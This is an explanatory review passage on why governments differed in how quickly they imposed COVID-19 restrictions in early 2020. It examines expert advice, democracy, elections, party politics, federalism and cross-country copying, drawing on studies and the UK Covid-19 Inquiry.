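Sweden and Denmark have similar levels of public trust, so trust cannot explain why Denmark imposed restrictions earlier in March 2020. The two countries also differed in who led the response. *Monotonous or pluralistic public discourse* describes elected leaders as the public face of Denmark's hard lockdown and leading health scientists as the face of Sweden's voluntary distancing. The contrast suggests that governments move more slowly when experts have more say.

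Expert access, meaning the ways specialists' knowledge reaches decision-makers, takes several forms. A government can routinely consult outside experts, give its own officials real influence over policy, appoint a minister trained in the field, or set up a ministry devoted solely to that field. Some of these arrangements predicted faster reactions to COVID-19, and others predicted slower ones.

| Arrangement | How researchers measured it | Link with school closures |
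|---|---|---|
| Routine consultation of outside experts | Score for how regularly governments take such advice early in decisions (Europe) | Later |
| Officials' influence over policy | Expert survey on civil services (worldwide) | Later |
| Minister trained in the field | Health or prime minister with a medical background (Europe) | Earlier |
| Dedicated ministry | Health ministry without other portfolios (Europe) | Earlier |

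### Advisers, doctors and health ministries in Europe

The score for outside advice comes from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Toshkov and colleagues expected regular advice to help in a crisis, though they noted that experts who wanted a proportionate response might slow a government down. Governments with higher scores acted later. But this estimate controls only for population, and well-run governments probably consult experts more, so the score may partly reflect government effectiveness.

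The researchers had clearer expectations about ministries and ministers. They reasoned that in a separate health ministry, health does not have to compete for attention with employment or welfare. A minister with medical training should understand an epidemic better, listen more to doctors and bring their concerns directly into the cabinet.

One of their models of school closures includes both factors, along with population and the date of the first case. The outcome is the natural logarithm of confirmed cases when schools closed, and the coefficients are −0.92 for a separate ministry and −1.31 for a medically trained minister. Countries with a separate ministry therefore closed schools at 60% fewer cases than similar countries without one (e^−0.92 ≈ 0.40), and those with a medically trained minister did so at 73% fewer (e^−1.31 ≈ 0.27). If cases double every three days, governments with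 a separate ministry closed schools about four days sooner, and those with a medically trained minister nearly six days sooner.

The estimates are rough. Based on their standard errors, the plausible range is about 32% to 89% fewer cases with a medically trained minister, and from no difference to 84% fewer with a separate ministry. Toshkov and colleagues describe both effects as significant, but the ministry result is significant only at the 10% level. A minister's medical background had no significant link with the timing of lockdowns.

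The model includes neither trust nor government effectiveness, so having a separate health ministry may just be a proxy for being in Eastern Europe. The sample is also so small that a handful of ministers could produce much of the result for medical training.

### Professional officials and influential officials

Cronert also asked which quality of the civil service explains why effective governments closed schools later. Cronert replaced the government effectiveness score with two scores from a pre-pandemic expert survey, one for officials' professionalism (how competent and impartial they are) and one for their policy influence (how much they shape decisions independently of politicians). Officials' influence accounted for the delay more than their professionalism did, and it also offset the tendency of democracies to close schools sooner.

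This evidence suggests that a government can have skilled officials without being slow. Delay was associated with officials' power over the decision. However, the survey covers fewer countries than Cronert's main analysis. It also describes the civil service as a whole in ordinary times, so it cannot show whether ministers listened to their epidemiologists in March 2020.

### Precaution and proportionality

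Cronert explains the delay with a theory about what experts and politicians want in an epidemic. Health officials tend to prefer proportionate responses, meaning narrower measures that fit the known risk, because they weigh the evidence for each measure against its harm. Politicians fear blame for doing too little, so they tend to prefer precautionary responses such as closing schools early.

Some evidence from the 2009 swine flu pandemic supports both halves of the theory. Case studies of Denmark and the Netherlands found that fear of such blame influenced political leaders. A survey of public health officials in the United States found that proportionality mattered more than politics in their decisions about closing schools.

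Rubin and de Vries (2020), in *Diverging sensemaking frames during the initial phases of the COVID-19 outbreak*, trace the difference to how experts and ministers understand a crisis. They use the Cynefin framework from management research, which classifies decision situations. In a "complicated" situation, analysis can find a good answer, so it makes sense to gather more data before acting. In a "chaotic" one, cause and effect are unclear, and leaders have to act first to limit the damage. Experts can treat an epidemic as complicated while ministers already treat it as chaotic.

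Influential expert officials can delay a closure by arguing for milder measures. They can also delay it by giving politicians someone to share the blame with, which weakens the politicians' reason to act early. This would happen even if the officials had no strong views about timing.

The theory that experts slow governments down is easy to overstate, because a proportionate response to a very large danger is drastic. We should expect experts to slow a government down only while they think the danger is small or cannot yet tell how large it is.

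### Denmark overrules its health authority

Danish experts thought the danger was small until very late. On 22 January, the Danish Health Agency put the risk of the virus reaching Denmark at "very small". It raised this to "small" on 28 January and "moderate" on 25 February, two days before the first Danish case. On 10 March, the health authorities projected that 600,000 people, a tenth of the population, would be infected within three months. The next day they still told the health ministry that deaths would follow the pattern of a serious flu season.

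That same day, 11 March, the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that schools and universities would close, non-essential public employees would stay at home and gatherings of more than 100 people would be illegal. This was a week before the date that Bol and colleagues give for Denmark's lockdown. Rubin and de Vries reconstructed the decision from press reports, official documents and internal emails that later became public. They found that the health authorities' list of options had not included closing schools or sending public employees home. Seven hours before the announcement, the head of the Danish Health Agency had sent an email arguing against school closures.

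Frederiksen said that "the authorities" had recommended the measures, and everyone assumed she meant the health authorities. Rubin and de Vries think the recommendation more likely came from a crisis staff led by the police.

On 13 March, Frederiksen announced the border closure at a press conference with no health officials present. The head of the agency said publicly the next day that the decision had no scientific basis. Frederiksen replied that acting only on existing evidence would put too many lives at risk, and that the health authorities had said weeks earlier that the disease would not reach Denmark.

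The government also took control of the decisions themselves. On 12 March, parliament moved the power to close schools and public institutions from the agency to the health ministry. Two days later, the ministry's most senior official told the agency to abandon proportionality in its testing policy and follow an extreme form of precaution.

Denmark fits the theory well, but its health agencies and ministers also disagreed about the facts. The agencies had first compared the virus with SARS and then with flu, while ministers were watching hospitals in northern Italy fill up. Better information in February might have led the experts to agree with ministers, even if they weighed risks the same way. Not all experts sided with the agency, and a former head of the State Serum Institute, Denmark's other main health authority, praised the government's gut reaction.

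Rubin and de Vries argue that a clash in Denmark, where officials and politicians usually get on well, makes similar clashes likely elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it does not show that experts elsewhere were also more cautious than politicians.

### The United Kingdom defers to its scientists

British politicians followed their experts for longer. They got scientific advice mainly through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, co-chaired with England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. On 12 March, the day after Frederiksen's announcement, Prime Minister Boris Johnson said British schools would stay open because the scientific advice was that closing them could do more harm than good.

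Until mid-March the plan was to slow the epidemic without stopping it. The BBC reports that Vallance later told the Inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable summer wave. According to Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor, the Inquiry found that Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containing individual cases, and preferred to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry called this the wrong approach, given how far the virus had already spread.

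Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, told a committee of MPs in May 2021 that he had not challenged the official plan sooner because he was "incredibly frightened" of overturning it and had asked himself, "what if I'm wrong?" He said everyone was telling him that suppressing the virus would make the epidemic five times worse in the winter. According to the transcript published by the UK Parliament, a data scientist in Johnson's office warned him on 7 March 2020 that the plan could be disastrous. He first pressed for faster action on 11 March and told Johnson on 14 March that the country would have to lock down.

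Cummings feared blame, as the theory says politicians and their aides do, but in Britain the fear led to delay. Once scientists have endorsed a plan, anyone who overrules them is responsible if the alternative fails. Frederiksen took that risk, while the British government waited several days before doing so.

Cummings became more confident after showing SAGE's papers to outsiders, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. He told the MPs that open scrutiny of the assumptions in January would have produced a better plan at least six weeks earlier. He was guessing in hindsight and defending his own record. Outsiders might also have disagreed with one another and slowed the response further.

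But the Inquiry's findings support part of his diagnosis. SAGE's organisers tended to choose experts they already knew, and one member of its modelling group, Leon Danon, told the Inquiry that modellers from two London institutions dominated the group and made its advice less robust (quoted in Hallett). SAGE also gave ministers a single agreed view, a practice it had adopted after a review of the swine flu response. Whitty told the Inquiry that this view was meant to indicate the range of opinion where necessary. But advice is still harder for a minister to challenge when experts present an agreed view than when they disagree openly.

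The scientists were guessing what politicians would accept. John Edmunds, a member of the modelling group, said the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it "was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable". Meanwhile, ministers cited the scientific advice as their reason for waiting. Hallett attributes this partly to the government, which never told its advisers clearly what it was trying to achieve or what it had ruled out. This kind of delay can happen even when experts do not prefer proportionate measures.

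Johnson does not seem to have been a precautionary politician either. Cummings said that Johnson thought the economic damage from restrictions was a greater danger than the disease, and kept returning to this view between 14 March and the lockdown. Boswell and colleagues attribute the difference between England and Denmark to the small circles around the two leaders. In their account, dysfunction around Johnson led to indecision, while centralised authority around Frederiksen made quick intervention possible. This could be true even if experts in both countries gave the same advice.

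### Advice that did not reach ministers

In other parts of the UK, ministers sometimes had little contact with the experts. Northern Ireland had no chief scientific adviser for the whole government. The health department's adviser, Ian Young, was ill from 12 February to 23 March 2020, and nobody summarised SAGE's papers for ministers there until Young set up a group to do so on 27 April. In Wales, the first invitation to SAGE went to a scientific adviser whose job did not cover health, so no Welsh representative attended until 11 February.

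Welsh ministers also received their public health agency's advice only through the chief medical officer. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, told the Inquiry that he could not rule out that more direct contact would have changed what his government did.

It is hard to tell whether better access would have led to earlier action. Scotland had a representative at SAGE from the first meeting, but all four UK governments imposed the lockdown on the same day, 23 March. Hallett found that the three devolved governments relied too heavily on London to lead.

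### When experts urged speed and leaders waited

By autumn 2020, British experts and politicians had changed places. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* lists several occasions when leaders received advice to act and did less, or acted later:

- **England:** The government imposed only weak restrictions despite warnings, and began a second national lockdown on 5 November. The Inquiry thinks a short lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened the later one or made it unnecessary.
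- **Wales:** Ministers heard on 5 October that further restrictions were necessary, but their two-week lockdown began 18 days later.
- **Northern Ireland:** Advisers called for six weeks of restrictions, and ministers introduced four weeks on 16 October.

England had also lifted most of its restrictions on 4 July against advice that this was high-risk.

This reversal is compatible with the theory if experts follow the evidence. In early March they had little information about how far the virus had spread, and many doubted that the public would accept a lockdown. By October they had far more tests and the experience of one lockdown, so strict measures were the proportionate response to rising cases. But ministers had seen the damage closures did, and they now risked blame for doing too much as well as for doing too little.

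In March 2020, delay sometimes came from politicians rather than experts. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that all four governments had "clear and compelling advice" to impose the lockdown of 23 March. Boris Johnson had hesitated the week before, after his own aides urged him to act.

The statistical studies of experts and reaction speed cover only the first months of 2020, when experts knew least, so their results may not hold for a later wave or for a threat that experts recognise early. The autumn examples come from one country and from an inquiry made with hindsight about the second wave. They show that experts can press for faster action, but not how often this happened elsewhere.

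Scotland acted quickly that autumn, with strict local measures, and avoided a nationwide lockdown. Its first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, had set up a separate scientific group in the spring, partly because she could not question SAGE's members directly. But Hallett found that the group often struggled to get direct access to senior decision-makers, and Wales acted late despite having a similar group.

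## Elections, parties and type of regime

Cronert argues that politicians close schools early because they fear blame. If so, autocrats should feel less of this pressure than elected leaders, because they depend on a small circle of supporters rather than the whole electorate. According to research by Flores and Smith that Cronert cites, natural disasters threaten autocrats mainly by bringing together displaced people who may then protest, and preventing deaths matters less for staying in power.

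It is just as reasonable to predict that democratic governments will react more slowly. Closures destroy jobs, and voters tend to judge leaders on the economy, especially in the year before an election. Democratic leaders may also hesitate to restrict freedoms that they and their voters value. When Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, introduced strict measures in March 2020, she spoke of her own fight for political freedom and of how hard it is to justify such restrictions in an open democracy. A leader can have all these motives at once, so we cannot tell from theory which will prevail.

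### Democracies and autocracies

Cronert measured democracy with an index from the Varieties of Democracy project, in which experts rate how free and fair a country's elections are and how freely people can speak and organise. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 10 was associated with a 35% higher daily chance of closing schools. A rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile, roughly from Turkey's level to Chile's, corresponded to closing schools 8 to 11 days sooner. The difference was 12 to 16 days where government effectiveness was low and 5 to 7 days where it was high.

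Cronert then split democracy into electoral competition, measured mainly by the size of the largest party, and popular participation, measured by voter turnout and referendums. Only competition was linked to earlier closures. A country with roughly Spain's levels of both would close its schools 4 to 7 days sooner than one like Iran, which has little of either. A country like Belarus, with high turnout but little competition, would take as long as Iran or slightly longer. This supports the theory about blame, since leaders have more reason to fear blame when they can lose elections.

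Sebhatu and colleagues found the opposite for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Using an index from the same project, they estimated a hazard ratio of 0.94 per point on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten of those points equal one of Cronert's, so their hazard ratio per Cronert point is 0.94^10, or 0.54. If 10% of comparable governments act on a given day, then among governments ten points more democratic, 13.5% would act by Cronert's estimate and 5.4% by Sebhatu and colleagues' estimate.

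An event-history analysis of 186 countries, published in the journal *Democratization* in 2023, found almost no difference in how soon liberal democracies, weaker democracies and two kinds of autocracy adopted eight containment measures and three kinds of economic support. There were a few exceptions. For example, weaker democracies and autocracies that hold elections imposed stricter limits on gatherings sooner than liberal democracies did. The overall conclusion was the same across 3,696 versions of the model with different starting points, controls and definitions of democracy.

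In *COVID-19 and democracy*, Sorsa and Kivikoski (2023) reviewed research from the first two years of the pandemic and found similar disagreement. Dempere linked democracy to a faster response, while Chen and colleagues and Lins and colleagues found no clear link. Chiplunkar and Das found that autocracies had stricter rules before their first case, but that democracies caught up within a week of their own first case. The table compares these studies with the others.

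| Study | Countries | What the researchers measured | Democracies were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronert | 170 | Days from 28 January to the first school closure | Faster |
| Dempere | 156 | Time taken to respond to the outbreak | Faster |
| Sebhatu and colleagues | OECD members | Day of adopting each measure | Slower |
| Toshkov and colleagues | Up to 31, in Europe | Confirmed cases at school closure and lockdown | Slower (freer countries) |
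| Chiplunkar and Das | 125 | Strictness of containment and health measures around the first case | Less strict at first, then level |
| Chen and colleagues | 152 | How quickly the Stringency Index rose | No clear difference |
| Lins and colleagues | 168 | Days from the first case to a strict isolation measure | No clear difference |
| Analysis in *Democratization* | 186 | Days from 30 January to each of 11 measures | No clear difference |

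### Why the studies disagree

The choice of countries probably explains much of the conflict between Cronert's findings and those of the studies of Europe and the OECD. Nearly all OECD members are democracies, so Sebhatu and colleagues mostly compared strong democracies with weaker ones such as Hungary and Turkey. The strongest democracies in the OECD also tend to have the most effective administrations, the most trusting citizens and the most open borders, any of which could be associated with delay. A worldwide sample includes more countries where the level of democracy doesn't match the effectiveness of the administration, such as El Salvador and Singapore, which gives researchers a better chance of separating the effects of the two.

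Well-run countries are more often democratic and tended to close schools later, so a model that leaves out government effectiveness may find no link with democracy. This cannot explain the result in *Democratization*, because that analysis controls for government effectiveness. It also controls for how strict a government's rules were the day before, which could hide part of any effect of democracy, since those rules reflect how quickly the government had already acted. But simpler models without that control gave the same result.

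The date from which reaction time is counted also matters. Counting from the first case leaves out anything governments did earlier, and Chiplunkar and Das found autocracies ahead in that earlier period. Those autocracies may not have acted on earlier dates than other countries. If the virus reached many of them late, they could have closed schools in mid-March, when other countries did, and still have acted before their first case. Cronert avoids this problem by comparing only countries whose first cases came on the same day.

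The studies also measure different outcomes. Chen and colleagues measured how quickly the Stringency Index rose, so a government that began early and tightened its rules gradually could look slower than one that began late and imposed all its rules at once. Cronert found that democracies were generally quicker to adopt containment measures, but not stay-at-home orders.

Cronert's finding is therefore good evidence about school closures but not about response speed in general. Two other studies described by Sorsa and Kivikoski suggest why no simple ranking of democracies and autocracies works. Engler and colleagues found that, in Europe, governments of stronger democracies were more reluctant to adopt measures that could conflict with democratic principles. Lundgren and colleagues found, in 180 countries, that weak democracies with poor preparedness were much more likely to declare a state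 of emergency than either dictatorships or strong, well-prepared democracies. If drastic action was most common among weak democracies, a straight line fitted from autocracy to democracy could slope up or down, depending on which countries are in the sample.

### Leaders who can run again

Comparing democracies with autocracies is a rough way to study electoral motives, because they differ in much more than elections. Pulejo and Querubín (2020), in *Electoral Concerns Reduce Restrictive Measures During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, instead compared leaders who could run again with leaders barred by term limits, who have less to gain from pleasing voters. If re-election matters, an approaching election should change the behaviour of leaders who can run and make little difference to the others.

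They studied 65 countries that limit the terms of their head of government, nearly all of them with presidential systems. In simplified form, their model is

S = a + b₁R + b₂P + b₃RP

S is the average Stringency Index from a country's first case to 29 May 2020. R is 1 if the leader can run again and 0 otherwise. P is minus the number of years from the first case to the next scheduled election, so it is −3 for an election three years away. The estimates are b₁ = −16.9, b₂ = 1.7 and b₃ = −5.4.

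At the same distance from an election, the difference in strictness between a leader who can run and one who cannot is b₁ + b₃P. With three years to go, the gap is only 0.6 points. The leader who can run is about 6 points less strict with two years to go, 11.5 points with one year and 17 points when the election is imminent. These last three gaps are large relative to the sample's average score of 68.

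The 5.4 points are the difference between leaders who can run and those who cannot in how strictness changed with each year closer to the election. Pulejo and Querubín describe the figure as the drop among leaders who can run, but that drop was 3.7 points a year (1.7 − 5.4). Among leaders who cannot run, strictness rose by 1.7 points a year, which is not distinguishable from zero. The estimate of 5.4 is fairly imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 9.5.

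This method rules out more alternative explanations than ordinary comparisons between countries do. Leaders in a final term may be more experienced, and countries about to vote may be busy organising the election, but neither difference alone would produce this pattern. A rival explanation needs a factor that differs between leaders who can run again and those who cannot, and differs more as elections approach. Pulejo and Querubín tested 48 characteristics for this pattern, including wealth, population density and links with China. Only the leader's previous margin of victory was significant, and one significant result out of 48 could easily be chance.

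Their claim that re-election concerns explain up to 24% of the variation in strictness is less convincing. The 24% is the highest figure from six versions of the model, and their preferred version explains 13%.

These results measure how strict governments were, not how fast they acted. Pulejo and Querubín come closest to measuring speed in a second analysis, which compares how strict countries were on the day they reached one confirmed case per 100,000 people. A government with looser rules at that stage has usually acted later or done less. The gap in this analysis was larger, at 8.1 points a year. Electoral timing made almost no difference to school closures, cancelled events or information campaigns, but it mattered for stay-at-home orders, workplace closures and limits on internal movement, which do more direct economic damage.

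Electoral motives could therefore encourage some closures and discourage others. Competition may push leaders to close schools early, as Cronert found, because voters see the government acting and the immediate cost to the economy is small. An approaching election may make the same leaders hold back on closing workplaces. This explanation only partly reconciles the two studies, since Cronert found that democracies were also generally quicker to close workplaces. Pulejo and Querubín also found no sign that leaders facing re-election tested less, and weak evidence that they traced contacts more.

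Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2022), in *The Political Economy of Early COVID-19 Interventions in US States*, compared lockdowns in the 50 states, Washington, DC and Puerto Rico. Governors who were running for re-election in 2020 or 2021 imposed stricter lockdowns and kept them in place about 15 days longer than other governors, against an average of 52 days. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt think these governors wanted to show voters they were competent. If they had mainly been courting business donors, they would probably have relaxed the rules sooner.

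Only 11 governors belonged to that group, and one of them never imposed a lockdown, so the 15 days could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 26. The outcome is also how long a lockdown lasted, not how soon it began. Still, the contrast with presidents is hard to dismiss. Voters may hold a president responsible for the national economy and a governor mainly for the local outbreak, especially while the federal government was adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Neither study tests this explanation.

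Individual elections suggest that voting dates mattered more after the first reaction than during it. Poland's government reacted quickly in March 2020 although a presidential election was due on 10 May, and President Andrzej Duda's ratings rose well above 50% (Flis and Kaminski, 2022, *Multi-player electoral engineering and COVID-19 in the polish presidential elections in 2020*). The government tried to keep the May date because it expected those ratings to fall as people tired of the lockdown, but the opposition forced a postponement to 28 June. In the weeks before that vote, the health ministry cancelled most restrictions although infections had not fallen substantially (*Balancing public health and civil liberties in times of pandemic*).

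In Georgia, the government hesitated to bring back unpopular restrictions before the parliamentary election of 31 October 2020. *The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia* quotes the prime minister saying on 7 October that "the political process comes first". It also cites an estimate that the election led to at least 100,000 additional cases and 1,250 additional deaths. That estimate includes the effect of rallies and other campaign events as well as the government's hesitation.

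### Female and male mayors in Brazil

Brazil's mayors could set their own containment measures in 2020 and faced municipal elections at the end of that year. *Gender and Electoral Incentives* (Chauvin and Tricaud, 2024) uses this setting to study how female and male mayors responded, comparing towns where a woman narrowly beat a man in 2016 with towns where a man narrowly beat a woman. The winner of a very close race is nearly random, so the two groups of towns should be alike except for the mayor. The towns were similar on a large set of social and political characteristics, although the female mayors had more education on average. Adjusting for education did not change the results.

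On average, female mayors closed non-essential businesses 56 days later than male mayors. Their towns had such restrictions for about ten fewer days than towns run by men in April 2020, but for about eight more days in each of September and October. Towns run by women had 0.5 more COVID-19 deaths per 10,000 inhabitants in April and May, and about one fewer per 10,000 in November and December. Chauvin and Tricaud do not claim that the closures caused the difference in deaths, since mayors also did things that the data do not record.

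The reversal is hard to explain by women simply caring more about the economy, or more about health. Chauvin and Tricaud explain it with a model in which voters give a female mayor less credit than a male mayor for the same measure. While voters doubt that the epidemic will reach them, they resent a woman's closures more than a man's, so she has more reason to wait. Once the danger is obvious, voters want protection, and a woman has to do more than a man to reassure them equally.

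Two checks support this account. The differences appeared only among mayors who could run again, and they were larger where voters were more likely to be biased, judging by a wide gender pay gap or a history of electing few female councillors. Among US governors, Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt found no significant difference between women and men, but only 10 of the 45 governors who imposed lockdowns were women.

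This is the strongest causal evidence about leaders' incentives in early 2020, because the close elections are nearly a natural experiment. However, it comes from one country, and from towns with close races, where electoral pressure is strongest. It also suggests why elections seem to speed up some governments and slow others. A leader who wants votes has to follow what voters believe about the danger, and in early 2020 those beliefs varied from place to place and changed within weeks. If so, elections would favour early action only where the public was already frightened.

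### Governing parties

The US federal government left decisions about closing schools and businesses to the states. *Pandemic Politics* (Adolph, Amano and colleagues, 2020) covers when governors first adopted five social distancing measures. The governor's party mattered by far the most to the timing, with Republicans acting later than Democrats, and the number of reported cases made little difference. When announcing the first results on 31 March, Christopher Adolph urged governors to follow public health experts "instead of partisan cues" (University of Washington, *Republican governors delayed key COVID-19 social distancing measures*, 2020). The governor's party also explained which states later required masks (Adolph, Amano and colleagues, *Governor partisanship explains the adoption of statewide mask mandates*, 2021).

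Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt tested whether Republican governors were just following their voters by controlling for Donald Trump's share of the 2016 vote in each state, along with factors such as age, urbanisation and hospital capacity. Without these controls, Republican governors were 26 percentage points less likely than Democrats to impose any lockdown. With them, the gap was about 12 points, so roughly half of the raw difference reflects other differences between the states. Republican governors' lockdowns were also about 13 days shorter than those of Democrats in similar states. The researchers suggest that Republican governors may have personally preferred lighter rules, been more open to business lobbying, or thought their own supporters were at less risk.

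In Europe, governments further to the right on a general left-right scale closed schools and locked down earlier, according to Toshkov and colleagues, who used an expert survey to place each prime minister's party on several scales. So did governments closer to the traditional, authoritarian and nationalist end of a scale of social values. The researchers had expected this second result, because such parties believe in the state's authority to manage society and are more willing to limit individual freedom. The researchers had also expected parties that favour free markets to delay, to protect businesses, but a party's economic position made no clear difference.

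The contrast with the United States means "right-wing" is not a useful predictor by itself. The Republican Party and Poland's governing party in 2020 were both conservative, but they viewed government orders very differently. The European result may also have little to do with ideology. The analysis controls only for population, and several governments at the nationalist end of the scale were in Eastern Europe, where closures came early for reasons that can't be distinguished with these data. The American evidence is stronger because governors share a legal system and a national press, and because the link between party and response remained after more extensive controls.

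### Federal states, coalitions and parliaments

Toshkov and colleagues found some evidence that governments that have to share power acted more slowly. The federal countries, which they listed as Austria, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland, had more confirmed cases when they acted, as did countries whose regions hold more power, whether or not they are formally federal. National and regional leaders may need time to agree, and a central government may wait longer for figures on infections and hospital beds.

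Part of the delay probably appears because Toshkov and colleagues counted only nationwide measures. Cronert counted the first closure anywhere in a country and found no significant link between its timing and the power of subnational governments.

A single national date obscures how much the timing of lockdowns varied within the United States. Puerto Rico locked down on 15 March and South Carolina on 7 April, while seven states, all with Republican governors, never did. On 28 March, President Trump considered a two-week quarantine of New York, New Jersey and parts of Connecticut, but dropped the idea over doubts that the federal government could enforce it. Dividing power between levels of government let some places act before there was a national policy, but it also made it harder for the federal government to get the others to act.

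Other constraints on governments seem to have mattered little. In Europe, coalitions with many parties, minority governments and countries with a second chamber of parliament were not significantly slower. In Cronert's worldwide data, neither a presidential system nor the number of political bodies able to block the government made a significant difference. The European analysis covers only 31 countries and could easily miss a modest effect, but the two results agree. Toshkov and colleagues suggest that cabinets concentrated decisions in a small central group and bypassed slower negotiations with parliament. Denmark fits this explanation because Mette Frederiksen's minority government took control of school closures within a day of announcing them.

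## Copying other governments

Countries differ widely in wealth, trust, politics and experience of epidemics, yet most governments imposed similar measures within the same few weeks. About 8% of countries were in stringent lockdown on 1 March 2020 and more than 90% were by the end of the month, according to *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (Oswald, Suchak and Malleson, 2023). The paper defines lockdown broadly (Ginzburg and colleagues found nationwide lockdowns in only half of their 50 countries), but the spread was still fast. By comparison, laws protecting soil, air and water took four to five decades to spread across rich countries and Central and Eastern Europe.

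Governments may have acted at about the same time because they copied one another or because they reacted separately to the same threat. To show copying, a researcher needs evidence that a government would have acted later, or not at all, if the others had done nothing.

Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, in *Follow my leader*, describe two reasons governments copy each other. Ministers may suspect that another government knows something they do not, or they may fear being blamed as laggards if they wait. Copying for the first reason may pass on useful information, but fear of blame can spread a measure whether or not it works. Researchers often cannot tell the two reasons apart. *Policy diffusion theory, evidence-informed public health, and public health political science*, a review of 39 articles, found that some researchers measure learning by counting how many neighbouring governments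 have adopted a policy. That count would also rise if governments were only afraid of falling behind.

### Thirty-six rich countries

The best-known study of copying in the pandemic is *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020). It covers the 36 countries that then belonged to the OECD, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. It uses the Oxford tracker to date five nationwide measures: school closures, workplace closures, cancelled public events, limits on internal movement and public information campaigns. All except the information campaigns spread to about 80% of the countries within two weeks in March. The analysis includes 138 of the 180 possible adoptions.

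The researchers used a Cox model that measured time from each country's first confirmed case. Their main variable was the number of countries in the same region that had already adopted the same measure. They divided the OECD into six regions (four in Europe, plus the Americas and Asia-Pacific) and controlled for deaths, wealth, tax revenue, inequality, hospital beds, age, urbanisation, population density and democracy.

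Each earlier adopter in a government's region was associated with a 32% higher daily chance that the government would adopt a measure, with a plausible range of 13% to 54%. These increases multiply, so a government with three earlier adopters in its region had about 2.3 times (1.32³) the daily chance of one with none. The association also appeared for each of the five measures separately.

The number of deaths in a country predicted little about how quickly its government adopted measures. The estimated effect was slower adoption where more people had died, but it is too imprecise to mean much. This is partly because few governments waited for many deaths. Italy had fewer than one death per 100,000 people when it locked down nationwide, and most other governments acted with far fewer. Sebhatu and colleagues suggest that governments were trying to prevent an epidemic rather than reacting to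 one. Using confirmed cases instead of deaths did not change their main results.

African governments seem to have paid more attention to their own outbreaks. Murray and Rutland (2022), in *Prioritizing public health*, studied 54 African countries, 41 of which ordered people to stay at home in the first five months of the pandemic. Medical factors and factors outside the country influenced those decisions. Political factors had a limited role, and the researchers detected no role for social or economic factors.

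### Why stronger democracies copied more

Within the OECD, stronger democracies were slower to adopt measures, but they responded more to what their neighbours did. In a further model, Sebhatu and colleagues let the influence of neighbours vary with a country's democracy score, *D*, which runs from 0 to 100. Each additional adopter in the region then multiplies the daily chance of adoption by

0.471 × 1.013^*D*

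At the average score of 83, an additional adopter raises the chance of adoption by roughly 40%. The increase is about 20% at a score of 74, one standard deviation below the average, and about 55% at 92, one standard deviation above. The 0.471 applies to a country with a score of zero, and every OECD member scores far higher. Below a score of about 58, the formula implies that governments became less likely to act when their neighbours did. That is implausible, but only Hungary and Turkey scored that low.

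Copying narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker democracies, but stronger democracies were still slower overall. When no neighbour had acted, each additional point on the democracy scale went with a 12% lower daily chance of acting. By these estimates, the gap would close only after about ten countries in the region had acted, and the largest region, Northern Europe, has ten members.

The researchers had not expected this result. One plausible reason is that elected leaders have more to lose from looking slow and can more easily justify restricting freedom when a neighbouring democracy has already done so. But timing could produce the same pattern. If stronger democracies hesitated until mid-March, many of their neighbours had already acted by then, so a response to anything else that alarmed them that week would look like a response to their neighbours.

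### Neighbours share an epidemic

The main objection to the study is that neighbouring governments may act alike partly because their countries share infections. The virus travels with commuters and tourists, so a government whose neighbours have just closed their schools probably has an outbreak of its own coming. The model also counts days from each country's first case, so it does not separate out events that alarmed every government on the same date, such as the news from Italian hospitals. The number of earlier adopters was rising on those same days, so some of the apparent copying could be a reaction to those events.

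Sebhatu and colleagues reply that a shared threat is "at best, a partial answer", because the number of earlier adopters nearby predicted a country's timing better than its own deaths, age structure and healthcare capacity did. They counted adopters by region because a threat common to all countries would not make nearby governments matter more than distant ones. The link was weaker when they counted adopters across the whole OECD. Adding the date of the WHO's pandemic declaration did not change the main results, but they left it out of the main analysis because it overlapped too much with the rising number of adopters.

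This deals fairly well with a threat common to the whole world, but a regional epidemic would also make nearby governments matter more. For example, according to the dates in *Precaution and Proportionality in Pandemic Politics*, Lebanon, Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Pakistan all confirmed their first cases between 21 and 25 February and first closed schools between 25 February and 1 March. Some of this may have been copying. But Iraq closed schools one day before Iran, which had the region's largest outbreak at the time, so Iraq could have been reacting to infections in Iran but not copying its school closures.

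Cronert found that countries were more likely to close schools when more of the other countries in their region had confirmed cases, even after accounting for their own cases. Each additional percentage point in the share of those countries with at least one confirmed case went with a 2.9% higher daily chance of closing schools, so a 30-point rise would multiply the chance by about 2.4. This strengthens the objection to Sebhatu and colleagues, who did not control for infections in neighbouring countries.

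The control is crude because a country with one case counts as much as Italy with thousands. Every current EU member had a confirmed case by 9 March, but only five of the 27 had closed any schools before that date. The control therefore hardly changed in Europe during the days when most governments there made their decisions. Cronert also did not count earlier closures nearby, so the analysis does not test for copying, and some of the 2.9% may come from copying. Separating the two would require a model that includes the number of infections and the number of closures in neighbouring countries.

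In *Contagious COVID-19 Policies*, Mistur, Givens and Matisoff (2020) offer better evidence of copying. Using daily data from 2020, they found that governments imitated their geographic neighbours and also countries with similar politics or the same language. Countries that share a language may not share a border, so a regional epidemic explains their similar policies less easily, although there is often a lot of travel between them too.

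Governments could also have acted alike because they had similar plans. *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that some national pandemic plans already included school closures, so the spread of school closures is weak evidence of copying. Border closures were not in the plans, so they are a better test of whether governments copied each other.

Together, these studies make it likely that governments copied one another, but the 32% probably overstates how much, because some of it must reflect the epidemic that neighbours shared.

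### Restrictions spread and reopening did not

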